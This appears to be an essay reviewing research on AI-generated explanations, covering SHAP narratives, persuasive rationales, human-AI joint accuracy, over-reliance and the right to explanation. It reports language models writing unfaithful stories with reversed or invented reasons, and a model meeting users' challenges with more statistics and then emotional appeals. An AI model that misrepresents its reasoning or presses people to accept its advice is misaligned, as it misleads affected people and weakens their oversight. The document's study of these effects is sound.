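These readers saw a list of the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could judge whether the story was plausible but not whether it matched the model. In another survey, 36 data scientists saw the SHAP values as well, and found the stories convincing in 77.8 percent of cases. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts." Only 38.9 percent agreed that the stories made them more confident in their understanding of the prediction, but 91.7 percent thought the stories would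 do this for a general audience.

A survey about mislabeled photographs gives a better idea of what made the stories convincing. Participants wrote their own explanation of why an image classifier had mislabeled a photograph, then compared it with one by GPT-4. For some explanations, GPT-4 had information about which part of the picture had caused the error, meaning that blurring that part changed the label. In a photograph of a lighthouse that the classifier had mistaken for a missile, that part was a cloud, which GPT-4 compared to a missile's trail. For other explanations, GPT-4 had no such information. People rated the informed explanations at least as convincing as their own 75.4 percent of the time, and the uninformed ones 66.8 percent of the time, so evidence about the classifier added only 8.6 percentage points. The uninformed explanations were in effect placebic, like "because I have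 to make copies," but much more plausible.

The fourth survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people acted as bank employees and answered four kinds of question about a credit model, once with a story and once with a chart of SHAP values.

| Task | Success with a story | Success with a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changes to two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
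| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The improvement on the first task is very large, but the task favored the stories. The prompt called for a summary at the end of each story, so participants may only have needed to match one summary to another. The second task is harder to pass this way, and the stories still helped, though less. The difference on the third task could easily be due to chance. Each question also concerned a different loan applicant, so some of the differences may come from the cases rather than the format.

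The last row matters most for acceptance. People who read stories were much better at identifying the model's reasons, but no more likely to agree with its decision. This is consistent with the hope that stories help people understand decisions without pushing them to comply. However, participants read in the instructions that their bank accepted only clients with above-average creditworthiness. They could therefore turn down an applicant whom the model rated as creditworthy without thinking the model was wrong, so the question is a poor measure of acceptance. Agreement also doesn't show whether stories make decisions more accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues tested this on language models, written explanations did not improve accuracy.

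### Feeling that one understands

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, studied whether written explanations increase trust by making people feel that they understand. They showed 128 people charts and images that explained the output of seven AI systems, including a credit model and a system that detects faulty circuit boards. Each person saw all seven both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The texts had six parts with headings, such as how to read the image and what it showed in this case, so they were not stories in Cedro and Martens' sense.

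On five-point scales, the texts raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained the most on both. A mediation analysis, like the one in the Dublin court study, found that perceived understanding carried nearly all of the gain in trust:

0.351 (effect of the text on understanding) × 0.682 (link between understanding and trust) = 0.239

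The total gain in trust was 0.255 in this analysis, so perceived understanding accounted for about 94 percent of it. In the Dublin study, perceived respect accounted for most of the gain. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since people may feel respected because someone helped them understand. But as in the Dublin study, a generally favorable impression could have raised both ratings.

The study measured perceived understanding by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works," but it didn't test whether they did understand it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have improved people's picture of the model or only given them an "illusion" of understanding. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking people to predict the model's output for a new case or to find a mistake in its reasoning. It could also include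 a placebic text, which has the form of an explanation but gives no real information.

Some of the texts also gave people a separate reason for trust. The prompt instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end by describing how the explanation helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards therefore mentioned that images of this kind had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but it does not explain why the system rejected a particular board.

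### Explanation as persuasion

Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, argue that designers should openly treat explanations as a form of persuasion. They distinguish explaining how an AI system works from explaining why it merits use. They apply Aristotle's three kinds of appeal (logic, the speaker's credibility and the listener's emotions) to both. They worry about useful systems that people ignore. In one company, only 10 percent of salespeople adopted a sales prediction tool with a reported accuracy of 90 percent.

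One example is an AI system that recommends a lower dose of insulin to a patient who plans to drink more than one unit of alcohol. A plain explanation gives the rule and what the dose would otherwise have been. In a friendlier version, the system asks whether the patient is planning more than one drink and suggests a small adjustment "to keep you feeling your best." Both give the same rule, but the second also includes a promise about how the patient will feel. It might persuade more people to take the right dose, but it would sound just as caring if the dose were wrong.

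Explanations can persuade people even without stories. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which people rated an AI agent as more intelligent when it explained itself in numbers, even if they did not understand them. A list of SHAP values can impress people in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that techniques for increasing credibility can create false confidence, and want developers to make sure signals of reliability are accurate before showing them to users.

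They also argue that people can benefit from a system without understanding it in depth. One tool tells loan applicants which changes to their finances would improve their chances. In a test, users rated it 5.61 out of 7 for helping them find such changes and 4.90 for being easy to understand. Nobody tested whether this difference was reliable, but it is plausible that applicants care more about what to do next than about how the model works.

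In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose "Explanatory AI," which would answer the question "Why does this make sense?" Existing methods would still explain how the algorithm decided. In their example, a hospital system recommends reducing a patient's blood pressure medication. The SHAP explanation lists values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney function. The narrative version recommends a lower dose because her readings have been good for a month and her kidney function has declined somewhat.

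A doctor would find this much more useful than three numbers. But the values for blood pressure and kidney function have opposite signs, so one counted toward the lower dose and the other against it, while the narrative presents both as reasons for it. The narrative also omits the patient's age, which had a larger value than the blood pressure readings, and adds a medical rationale (being gentler on her kidneys) that is not in the numbers. It is a justification, meaning that it gives reasons why the recommendation could be right. If the doctor reads it as an account of what caused the recommendation, she will be checking reasons that the system may not have used.

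### Stories that misstate the decision

This example is invented, but language models make similar mistakes when they write about real data. Martens and colleagues print a story about a loan applicant whom the model rejected. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived in their own house, although the data listed them as renting. Any applicant would notice this error immediately, so the story would fail Fisher's fidelity test. The applicant might then conclude that the lender had confused them with someone else, and dispute a decision that the model had based on the correct facts.

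She would be much less likely to notice a mistake about which way a factor counted, because she has no experience of the model to compare it with. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one such story, in which a language model attributed a borrower's high risk to age, income, home ownership status and the plan to spend the loan on a business venture. According to the values in the prompt, age, income and the venture all lowered the risk, so three of the four claims that could be checked were backward. The story also left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. The text was fluent and identified the risk level correctly, so a casual reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

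The same values can also produce contradictory stories. Cedro and Martens used GPT-4.1 with several prompts to explain a favorable prediction for the 22-year-old. GPT-4.1 wrote that her youth raised her risk when given one prompt, and that it lowered her risk when given another. With the XAIstories prompt, it described her youth as a possible concern that other factors outweighed. If negative values lower the risk, as they do in the narrative about her car loan, only the claim that her youth lowered her risk is right. Yet XAIstories was among the top-scoring methods on the measures of narrative quality.

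Common expectations may explain some of these mistakes. Most people would guess that a 22-year-old is a riskier borrower than a 40-year-old, and that a high income is reassuring. When a factor affects a model's calculation in the opposite direction, a language model generating a plausible story may reverse the effect to match what people expect. The false story then sounds more believable than a faithful one would. This does not explain every case, since the story about the venture loan got the direction of income's effect wrong even though the correct direction was the more intuitive one.

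Pressure to make the story fit the verdict may also cause errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavorable predictions about credit, jobs and education, and found that some of the stories contained plausible but false statements. A refusal is especially hard to explain when the applicant's main factors all count in her favor.

A lender can refuse an applicant even when her factors lowered her predicted risk overall, because SHAP values measure how far each factor moves a prediction from the average, while the decision depends on a threshold. In the credit data, the researchers set the threshold at a predicted risk of 25 percent. Suppose the average prediction is 40 percent and an applicant's is 30 percent. Her factors lowered her risk by 10 points, but she is still above the threshold, so the lender refuses her. The faithful explanation is that she is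 a better risk than average but not good enough for this lender. A language model that has to explain the refusal using her three largest factors could easily present one of them as a fault, even if all three lowered her risk.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that these mistakes affect some social groups more than others, because some feature values trigger false statements more often and those values are more common in some groups. When the language models also knew a person's sex, race or other protected attribute, they explained less to people from groups that have faced discrimination or that people associate with worse outcomes, or described them more negatively. A more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the protected attributes removed most of the other differences, but neither measure was sufficient alone.

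An inaccurate explanation could seriously harm people who want to challenge a decision. The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the decision. An applicant who reads that her credit history counted against her, when it helped, may spend months trying to repair it.

Software can catch some of these errors before anyone reads the story. In the system that He and Martens (2026) describe in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, one AI agent reads the story and extracts each feature's rank in importance, direction of effect and value. The system compares these with the original SHAP table and lists any mismatches, and a second agent looks up the correct entries and gives instructions for correcting the story. A check like this should detect a reversed sign or a renter described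 as a homeowner. It cannot verify the reasons that a language model adds from its own knowledge, because the SHAP table contains nothing to check them against. For example, GPT-4.1 suggested that the 22-year-old's large loan request might signal confidence in her ability to repay.

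## Explanations that win acceptance for wrong decisions

A faithful explanation describes how a model reached its output, but the output may still be wrong. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends, they will follow more of its good and bad advice. Whether their decisions improve overall depends on how often the system is right and how well people would have done without it.

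### How acceptance changes accuracy

Suppose someone sees an AI system's recommendation and either accepts it or sets it aside and works out an answer alone. The share of final answers that are right, or the joint accuracy of the person and the system, is:

T = a[r_c + (1 − r_c)h_c] + (1 − a)(1 − r_i)h_i

Here a is the AI system's accuracy, and r_c and r_i are the shares of its correct and incorrect recommendations that the person accepts. The person's own accuracy is h_c after rejecting a correct recommendation and h_i after rejecting an incorrect one. When the system is right, the person can be right by accepting its answer or by reaching the same answer independently. To be right when the system is wrong, the person has to reject its answer and then find the correct one.

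Take a person with h_c = 0.7 and h_i = 0.4, who does worse on the cases that the system gets wrong because those cases are harder for everyone. Without an explanation, this person accepts 60 percent of correct recommendations and 50 percent of incorrect ones. With an explanation, they accept 80 percent of both. If the system is 90 percent accurate, their joint accuracy with the explanation is:

0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.854

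The table compares this system with one that is 60 percent accurate.

| AI accuracy | Person ignores the AI | AI without explanation | AI with explanation | Person always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.0% | 81.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 59.6% | 60.0% |

The same explanation improves decisions with the first system and makes them slightly worse with the second. If an explanation raises r_c by Δr_c and r_i by Δr_i, and the person's own accuracy stays the same, the change in joint accuracy is:

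ΔT = a(1 − h_c)Δr_c − (1 − a)h_iΔr_i

The first term is the gain from accepting correct recommendations that the person would otherwise have replaced with a mistake. The second is the loss from accepting incorrect recommendations that the person would otherwise have corrected. In the example, ΔT = 0.06a − 0.12(1 − a), so the explanation helps only if the system's accuracy, a, is above two-thirds.

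A company that tracked only acceptance rates would miss this problem. Overall acceptance rises from 59 to 80 percent with the better system and from 56 to 80 percent with the worse one, so the company would see the bigger improvement where its decisions had got worse.

Even with the better system, the explanation makes the person worse at telling when the system is wrong. They used to accept correct recommendations somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but now they accept both equally often. The share of the system's mistakes that they correct falls from 20 percent to 8 percent. Joint accuracy still rises because the person defers more to a system that is usually right.

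These acceptance rates are invented, but real ones can be similar. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people with no AI experience who saw a written explanation switched to the system's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

If a system is accurate enough, people may do best to accept all its decisions. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at three US universities asked AI models and 346 experienced managers which of two ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly for almost four in five pairs, and the best human forecasters for about three in five. Combining the human and AI forecasts was less accurate than using the AI forecasts alone. The researchers combined forecasts that people and AI had made separately,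 so the study does not show how people respond to advice. But for a task like this, an explanation that made people defer more would probably improve their decisions.

### Neutral and persuasive stories

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether stories make people's decisions more accurate. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether secondary school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in a census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and three groups also read GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right.

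People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. Persuasive explanations had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. Extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive.

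The researchers analyzed the AI model's correct and incorrect predictions separately to find out why following the model more often had not made people more accurate. People who saw only the predictions followed the correct ones more often than the incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions as much as on correct ones, and sometimes more. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

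The experiment also cannot rule out a small benefit. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected an incorrect prediction was right (h_i = 1) and anyone who rejected a correct one was wrong (h_c = 0). The change in accuracy is therefore aΔr_c − (1 − a)Δr_i. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time (a ≈ 0.7). If explanations had raised reliance on correct and incorrect predictions by 5 percentage points each, accuracy would have risen by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss a difference of that size.

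About 30 percent of participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 22.5 percent in the persuasive group and 23.8 percent in the extremely persuasive group. This difference could be due to chance. Participants took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, which would matter when people have to decide quickly at work.

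### Screening proposals for a health prize

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied real decisions at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding. In the 2024 competition on health equity, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 proposals were good enough for the next round. Seventy-two were experts connected with MIT Solve, and the others were volunteers from its wider community. The evaluators made some decisions without AI, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

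Lane and colleagues describe the rationales as plausible text that GPT-4 generated from patterns in its training data, the same way it generated the recommendation. They were not faithful explanations, because they did not show what had caused the recommendation.

An early version of the paper reports that the rationales mattered most where evaluators had little to check them against. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

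Later versions compare the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. The most recent is the abstract of a talk that Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave to the research group TECHNIS in November 2026. It reports that recommendations brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts' only when they came without a rationale, even though evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale more often. The rationales mainly made evaluators follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down substantially more proposals that the experts thought should advance.

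An earlier conference paper about the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help did better than evaluators with none. Whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI therefore seems to depend on which analysis is used. In both versions, adding the rationale did not improve on the recommendation alone.

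Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75 percent of the time whether or not they saw a rationale. Evaluators without AI help matched its verdict 54 percent of the time. So most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale may have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. Okoone says the researchers attribute the pull toward rejection to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal is also easier to justify, because it commits nobody to spending money.

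The formula for joint accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes can do much more harm than others. Judges in the next round can still reject a weak proposal that evaluators pass, but nobody looks again at a strong one that evaluators reject. If an explanation led evaluators to pass ten fewer weak proposals and reject ten more strong ones, it would make the competition worse at finding good ideas without changing joint accuracy.

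The experts' verdicts are also a less certain standard of correctness than a later cancer diagnosis. According to Okoone, there were four experts, and they too could only estimate which proposals were promising. The experiment shows that rationales moved evaluators away from expert opinion, which is good but imperfect evidence that the evaluators' decisions were wrong.

### Diagnosing skin conditions

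Wrong answers are easier to identify in medicine. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues studied how 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. The model, which the researchers designed to work about equally well on different skin tones, made participants more accurate and reduced the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin.

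Explanations written by a language model amplified the effect of an AI diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. DHInsights reports that when the diagnosis was right, a written explanation raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with an explanation and by 14.6 percent without one. Participants who read explanations often became more confident whether or not the AI was right.

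If these figures are percentage points, a diagnosis with an explanation would improve decisions, compared with no AI help, only if the AI model was right more than 21.1 ÷ (21.1 + 13.4) = 61 percent of the time. Compared with a diagnosis alone, adding the explanation made decisions another 6.5 points worse when the diagnosis was wrong. To make up for this, the explanation would have to improve decisions when the diagnosis was right by only about 0.7 points if the model was right 90 percent of the time, but by about 4.3 points if it was right 60 percent of the time.

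Members of the public were more likely than physicians to accept the AI model's wrong answers. Xu told MIT IMES, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who could gain most from AI are often "the ones most likely to be led astray by it." This fits the formula. Someone with little medical knowledge is often wrong without help, so they gain a lot by accepting a correct diagnosis, but they are also unlikely to notice an incorrect one.

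According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians, like the other group studied, deferred more to the AI model if they saw its recommendation before making their own diagnosis. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they also saw the explanation beforehand.

Such deference does the most harm where people would have done better alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the AI model did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image had unusual features or contained something irrelevant. A physician who accepts a persuasive explanation for one of these unusual or cluttered images gives up that advantage.

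### Tasks where explanations help people find mistakes

The formula for the change in joint accuracy assumes that an explanation affects only whether people accept a recommendation. But an explanation can also help people solve the problem. If the stated reasons for a wrong answer contain an obvious flaw, a reader may reject the answer and see what the right one is. This would lower r_i and raise h_i.

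Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this depends on the task. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either a short text or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the model's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Their confidence, measured on a five-point scale, stayed about the same after the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

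In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten harder puzzles of the same kind. In the third, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose each set of ten so that the AI model was right on six items and wrong on four. The table shows how often students were right when the model was right and when it was wrong. Overall accuracy is 0.6 times the first percentage plus 0.4 times the second.

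| Task and AI help | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer and explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
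| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who read explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI model's mistakes, while those who saw the probability it gave to each option recovered from 37.5 percent. This looks like the pattern in the skin study, but the differences in recovery between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and each group had only 20 students. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models. The result is a reason to test the idea again with more people, but it isn't good evidence that explanations hid the mistakes.

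If the differences are real, the better kind of help would again depend on the AI model's accuracy. The explanation group did 8.4 points better when the model was right and 21.3 points worse when it was wrong, so explanations would be better if the model was right more than about 72 percent of the time.

On the LSAT questions, explanations written by a language model helped in both cases. Students who read them were right 72.5 percent of the time, significantly more often than any other group and more often than the AI model, which was right 60 percent of the time, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. It is less certain that the explanations helped students correct the AI's mistakes than that they improved overall accuracy, because the paper gives identical test statistics for both results, which may be a copying error.

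Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are verbal arguments. A student can compare each step of the explanation with the text of the question. They would have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes to check it. But the two experiments also used different AI models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed, so the task may not be the only reason the results differed.

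Explanations can help doctors too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to explain a suggested diagnosis to physicians, including radiologists. Physicians were 7.2 percent more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with no explanation, and 9.7 percent more accurate than with a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could account for the findings. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct errors.

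This result may differ from the skin study's because physicians can check each step of an argument against the scan and their medical knowledge, while an untrained person reading about a mole can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. The evaluators at MIT Solve were in a similar position to the untrained reader when GPT-4 gave subjective grounds for rejecting a proposal. Explanations seem most likely to improve decisions when readers can check the claims in them, although no experiment here directly varied whether they could.

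### Language models as judges

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants because this lets them collect thousands of judgments cheaply. In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, language models became more confident but no more accurate when they read explanations of electricity forecasts. The researchers also corrupted some of the data behind the forecasts and asked the models to flag predictions that should not be trusted. The models appeared to flag fewer of these when they had an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues think the explanations made the forecasts look normal by giving ordinary-sounding reasons for abnormal data.

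In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), detailed records of how work had been done led some language models to make the opposite error, confidently rejecting correct work. The models made 4,551 judgments about whether work complied with a set of rules, and the evidence of any violation was always visible. The records did not make the models miss violations, so a test that counted only missed violations would not have detected the problem.

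Neither result shows how people would respond, but both matter to companies that use one AI system to check another. For these companies, adding explanations could increase wrongful approvals in one task and wrongful rejections in another.

### Helping people reject wrong advice

The simplest remedy is to show how uncertain the system is about each answer. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by several of the same researchers. Participants made better decisions when they saw a model's uncertainty as well as its predictions. In a 2021 experiment by some of the same researchers, adding an explanation to the predictions did not improve people's decisions.

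A model's stated uncertainty can help people only if it is informative. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80 percent probability, for example, about 80 percent of them are right. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the AI model often gave wrong answers a very high probability. Students who saw these probabilities were right about as often (47.0 percent of the time) as students who saw only the answer (48.5 percent). People can also misread accurate information about uncertainty, as many of the nurses and managers did in Rollwagen and colleagues' scheduling study.

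A computer can sometimes use the probabilities better than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5 percent if a program had accepted the AI model's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of its second choice, and had otherwise used the student's answer. Accuracy was 60.5 percent when the students decided for themselves. The researchers based this calculation on answers they had already collected, so the rule still needs a test with new participants.

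Another remedy is to have people form a view before they see the AI system's answer. HospiMedica reports that the skin study's findings support this, since people deferred more when the AI diagnosis came first. Time (2026) describes similar results from research on a different kind of task. When participants had enough time, those who used AI early did worse, partly because they settled too soon on the AI model's framing of the problem. Those who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more with opposing views.

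Thinking first can also lead people to reject correct advice. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, students who disagreed with the AI model switched to its answer 81.8 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9 percent of the time when they were most confident. If committing to an answer makes people more confident in it, they will resist more of the AI system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Likewise, the arbiters in the British screening study rejected correct recalls as well as false alarms. Whether thinking first is worthwhile depends on the same quantities as before, above all the system's accuracy.

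Warnings may also help. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of several ways to discourage over-reliance on language models. A disclaimer that stayed on screen tended to improve people's judgment about when to rely on the model. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people's decisions.

According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers propose showing evaluators reasons both for and against each proposal, or explicitly inviting them to disagree. They have not tested either idea. Spitzer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the first. Physicians did worse with a list of possible diagnoses, which also directs attention to alternatives, than with an argument for a single diagnosis.

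Asking an AI system to justify its answer can expose people to more persuasion, even when they ask in order to protect themselves. In a study described by MIT Sloan, researchers examined 4,339 prompts from consultants who used a language model at work. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, the model typically replied with more statistics and information supporting it. If they kept pressing, its replies became more emotional. A consultant would do better to check the recommendation against a source that the model did not write.

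## Whether refusing a correct decision can be reasonable

People who refuse a correct decision usually do not know that it is correct, so whether the refusal is sensible depends on what they had reason to believe at the time. The arbiters in the British screening study, for example, missed some cancers by overruling the AI tool, but they were usually right to overrule it.

A person might also object to a decision they know is correct. A dismissed teacher could accept that she was one of the worst in her district and still complain that nobody would tell her how the city had judged her. Better evidence that the city was right would not answer this complaint, because she thinks the city owed her an explanation.

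### The case for accuracy alone

Some philosophers think that neither kind of objection should stand in the way of a reliable system. Their case goes like this:

1. In high-stakes decisions, what matters most is getting the right outcome as often as possible.
2. Some AI systems get the right outcome more often than the people who would otherwise decide.
3. A system can be reliable even if nobody can explain its outputs.
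4. Human decision-makers often cannot explain their own decisions accurately, and society lets them decide anyway.
5. So people should follow the more reliable system, and refusing it because it is opaque does harm for no good reason.

Buijsman (2026) discusses several versions of this argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* before rejecting it. Alex London points out that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they worked. London argues that where nobody understands the causes of a disease, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients who then go undiagnosed or have needless tests.

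Durán and Jongsma defend the third step, arguing that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because it comes from a reliable system. By "reliable" they mean more than a good test score. A system that inferred criminality from photographs of faces might do well in testing but fail their standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

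An accurate system could still discriminate. Krishnan argues that researchers do not need an explanation to find discrimination, because they can compare outcomes between groups and correct biases without knowing how the system works.

Buijsman connects these views with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, where courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict is justified if the court followed a procedure that generally convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. By the same reasoning, a patient diagnosed by a reliable system has no grounds for complaint even if the diagnosis is wrong, and so has none if it is correct.

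Buijsman replies to the fourth step that human explanations are useful even when imperfect, because other people can judge them. Explaining takes effort, so the practice probably exists because it improves decisions. This is a conjecture, and it supports AI explanations only if they expose mistakes as effectively as human explanations do. In the skin-diagnosis study, written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI model's mistakes.

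### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

Buijsman divides the reasons for requiring explanations into two kinds. Outcome-based reasons are that explanations lead to better decisions. Procedural reasons are that people should be able to understand and influence decisions about them, whatever the results. The outcome-based argument meets the accuracy-alone view on its own terms:

1. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the final decision with the AI system's help.
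2. So the outcome depends on how well people use the system as well as on its accuracy.
3. People who see only an output often follow it when it is wrong or refuse it when it is right.
4. People also need to know the reasoning behind a decision to challenge it, or to fix the system that got it wrong.
5. So someone who cares only about outcomes still has reason to want explanations.

Good evidence supports the third step. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without AI and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was 86 percent accurate. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements, which explains why the system helped so little but not why accuracy fell slightly. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those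 with an 85 percent accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one.

Participants in the hotel experiment would have done much better to follow the system, so the experiment does not show that refusing accurate advice is reasonable. Buijsman treats such refusals as a predictable human failing that designers must allow for, which is compatible with calling them a bias.

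It is also uncertain whether explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that counterfactuals and lists of important features have done little to improve people's decisions, and suggests this is because people still do not understand the system. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have worked better in a few studies. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it when its answers got worse.

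Someone who values only accuracy could reply that if people worsen the results of an accurate system, they should be taken out of the decision. In the study of Kickstarter ventures, AI forecasts did better alone than when combined with human ones. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. The case against replacing people then rests on procedural reasons.

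Buijsman concludes from both kinds of reason that institutions should avoid AI systems that largely make a high-risk decision and leave a person to check it. They can still use opaque systems in roles that let people explain the final decision without referring to the AI. For example, one system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and which tests to run next. Doctors then decide from test results that they understand. At a health insurer, a system automatically pays straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who decided.

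These arrangements have drawbacks. If an AI system could recognize sepsis better than doctors reading the same tests, limiting it to suggesting tests would lead to avoidable deaths. In Buijsman's third example, a Swedish trial, a radiologist and an AI system screened mammograms independently. Whether this prevents people from refusing correct decisions depends on how disagreements are settled. As Buijsman describes the trial, a flag from either was enough for further testing. In the British study, the initial judgments were also independent, but arbiters settled disagreements and refused some correct recalls.

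### The moral right to an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) builds on the procedural reasons to argue for a moral right to explanation. On this account, people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and places a tolerable burden on everyone.

Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy. It includes being able to tell decision-makers what one wants and values, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of these things. The authorities arrest, try and execute him without telling him the charge, so he could neither have obeyed the law nor shown that he had.

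Vredenburgh's real example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, DC, introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

The right applies to powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and only when the stakes are high. Decision-makers must describe their rules in outline, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what generally leads to a better result, but they do not have to explain every calculation. They must also provide free expert help so that people can use this information.

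An outline of how a system works can be enough to reveal a mistake. The Australian government looked for welfare fraud with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. This made seasonal workers appear to have earned money in periods when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

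Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque system that distributes serious harms or entitlements if people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. If the system distributes benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided it puts all applicants on an equal footing.

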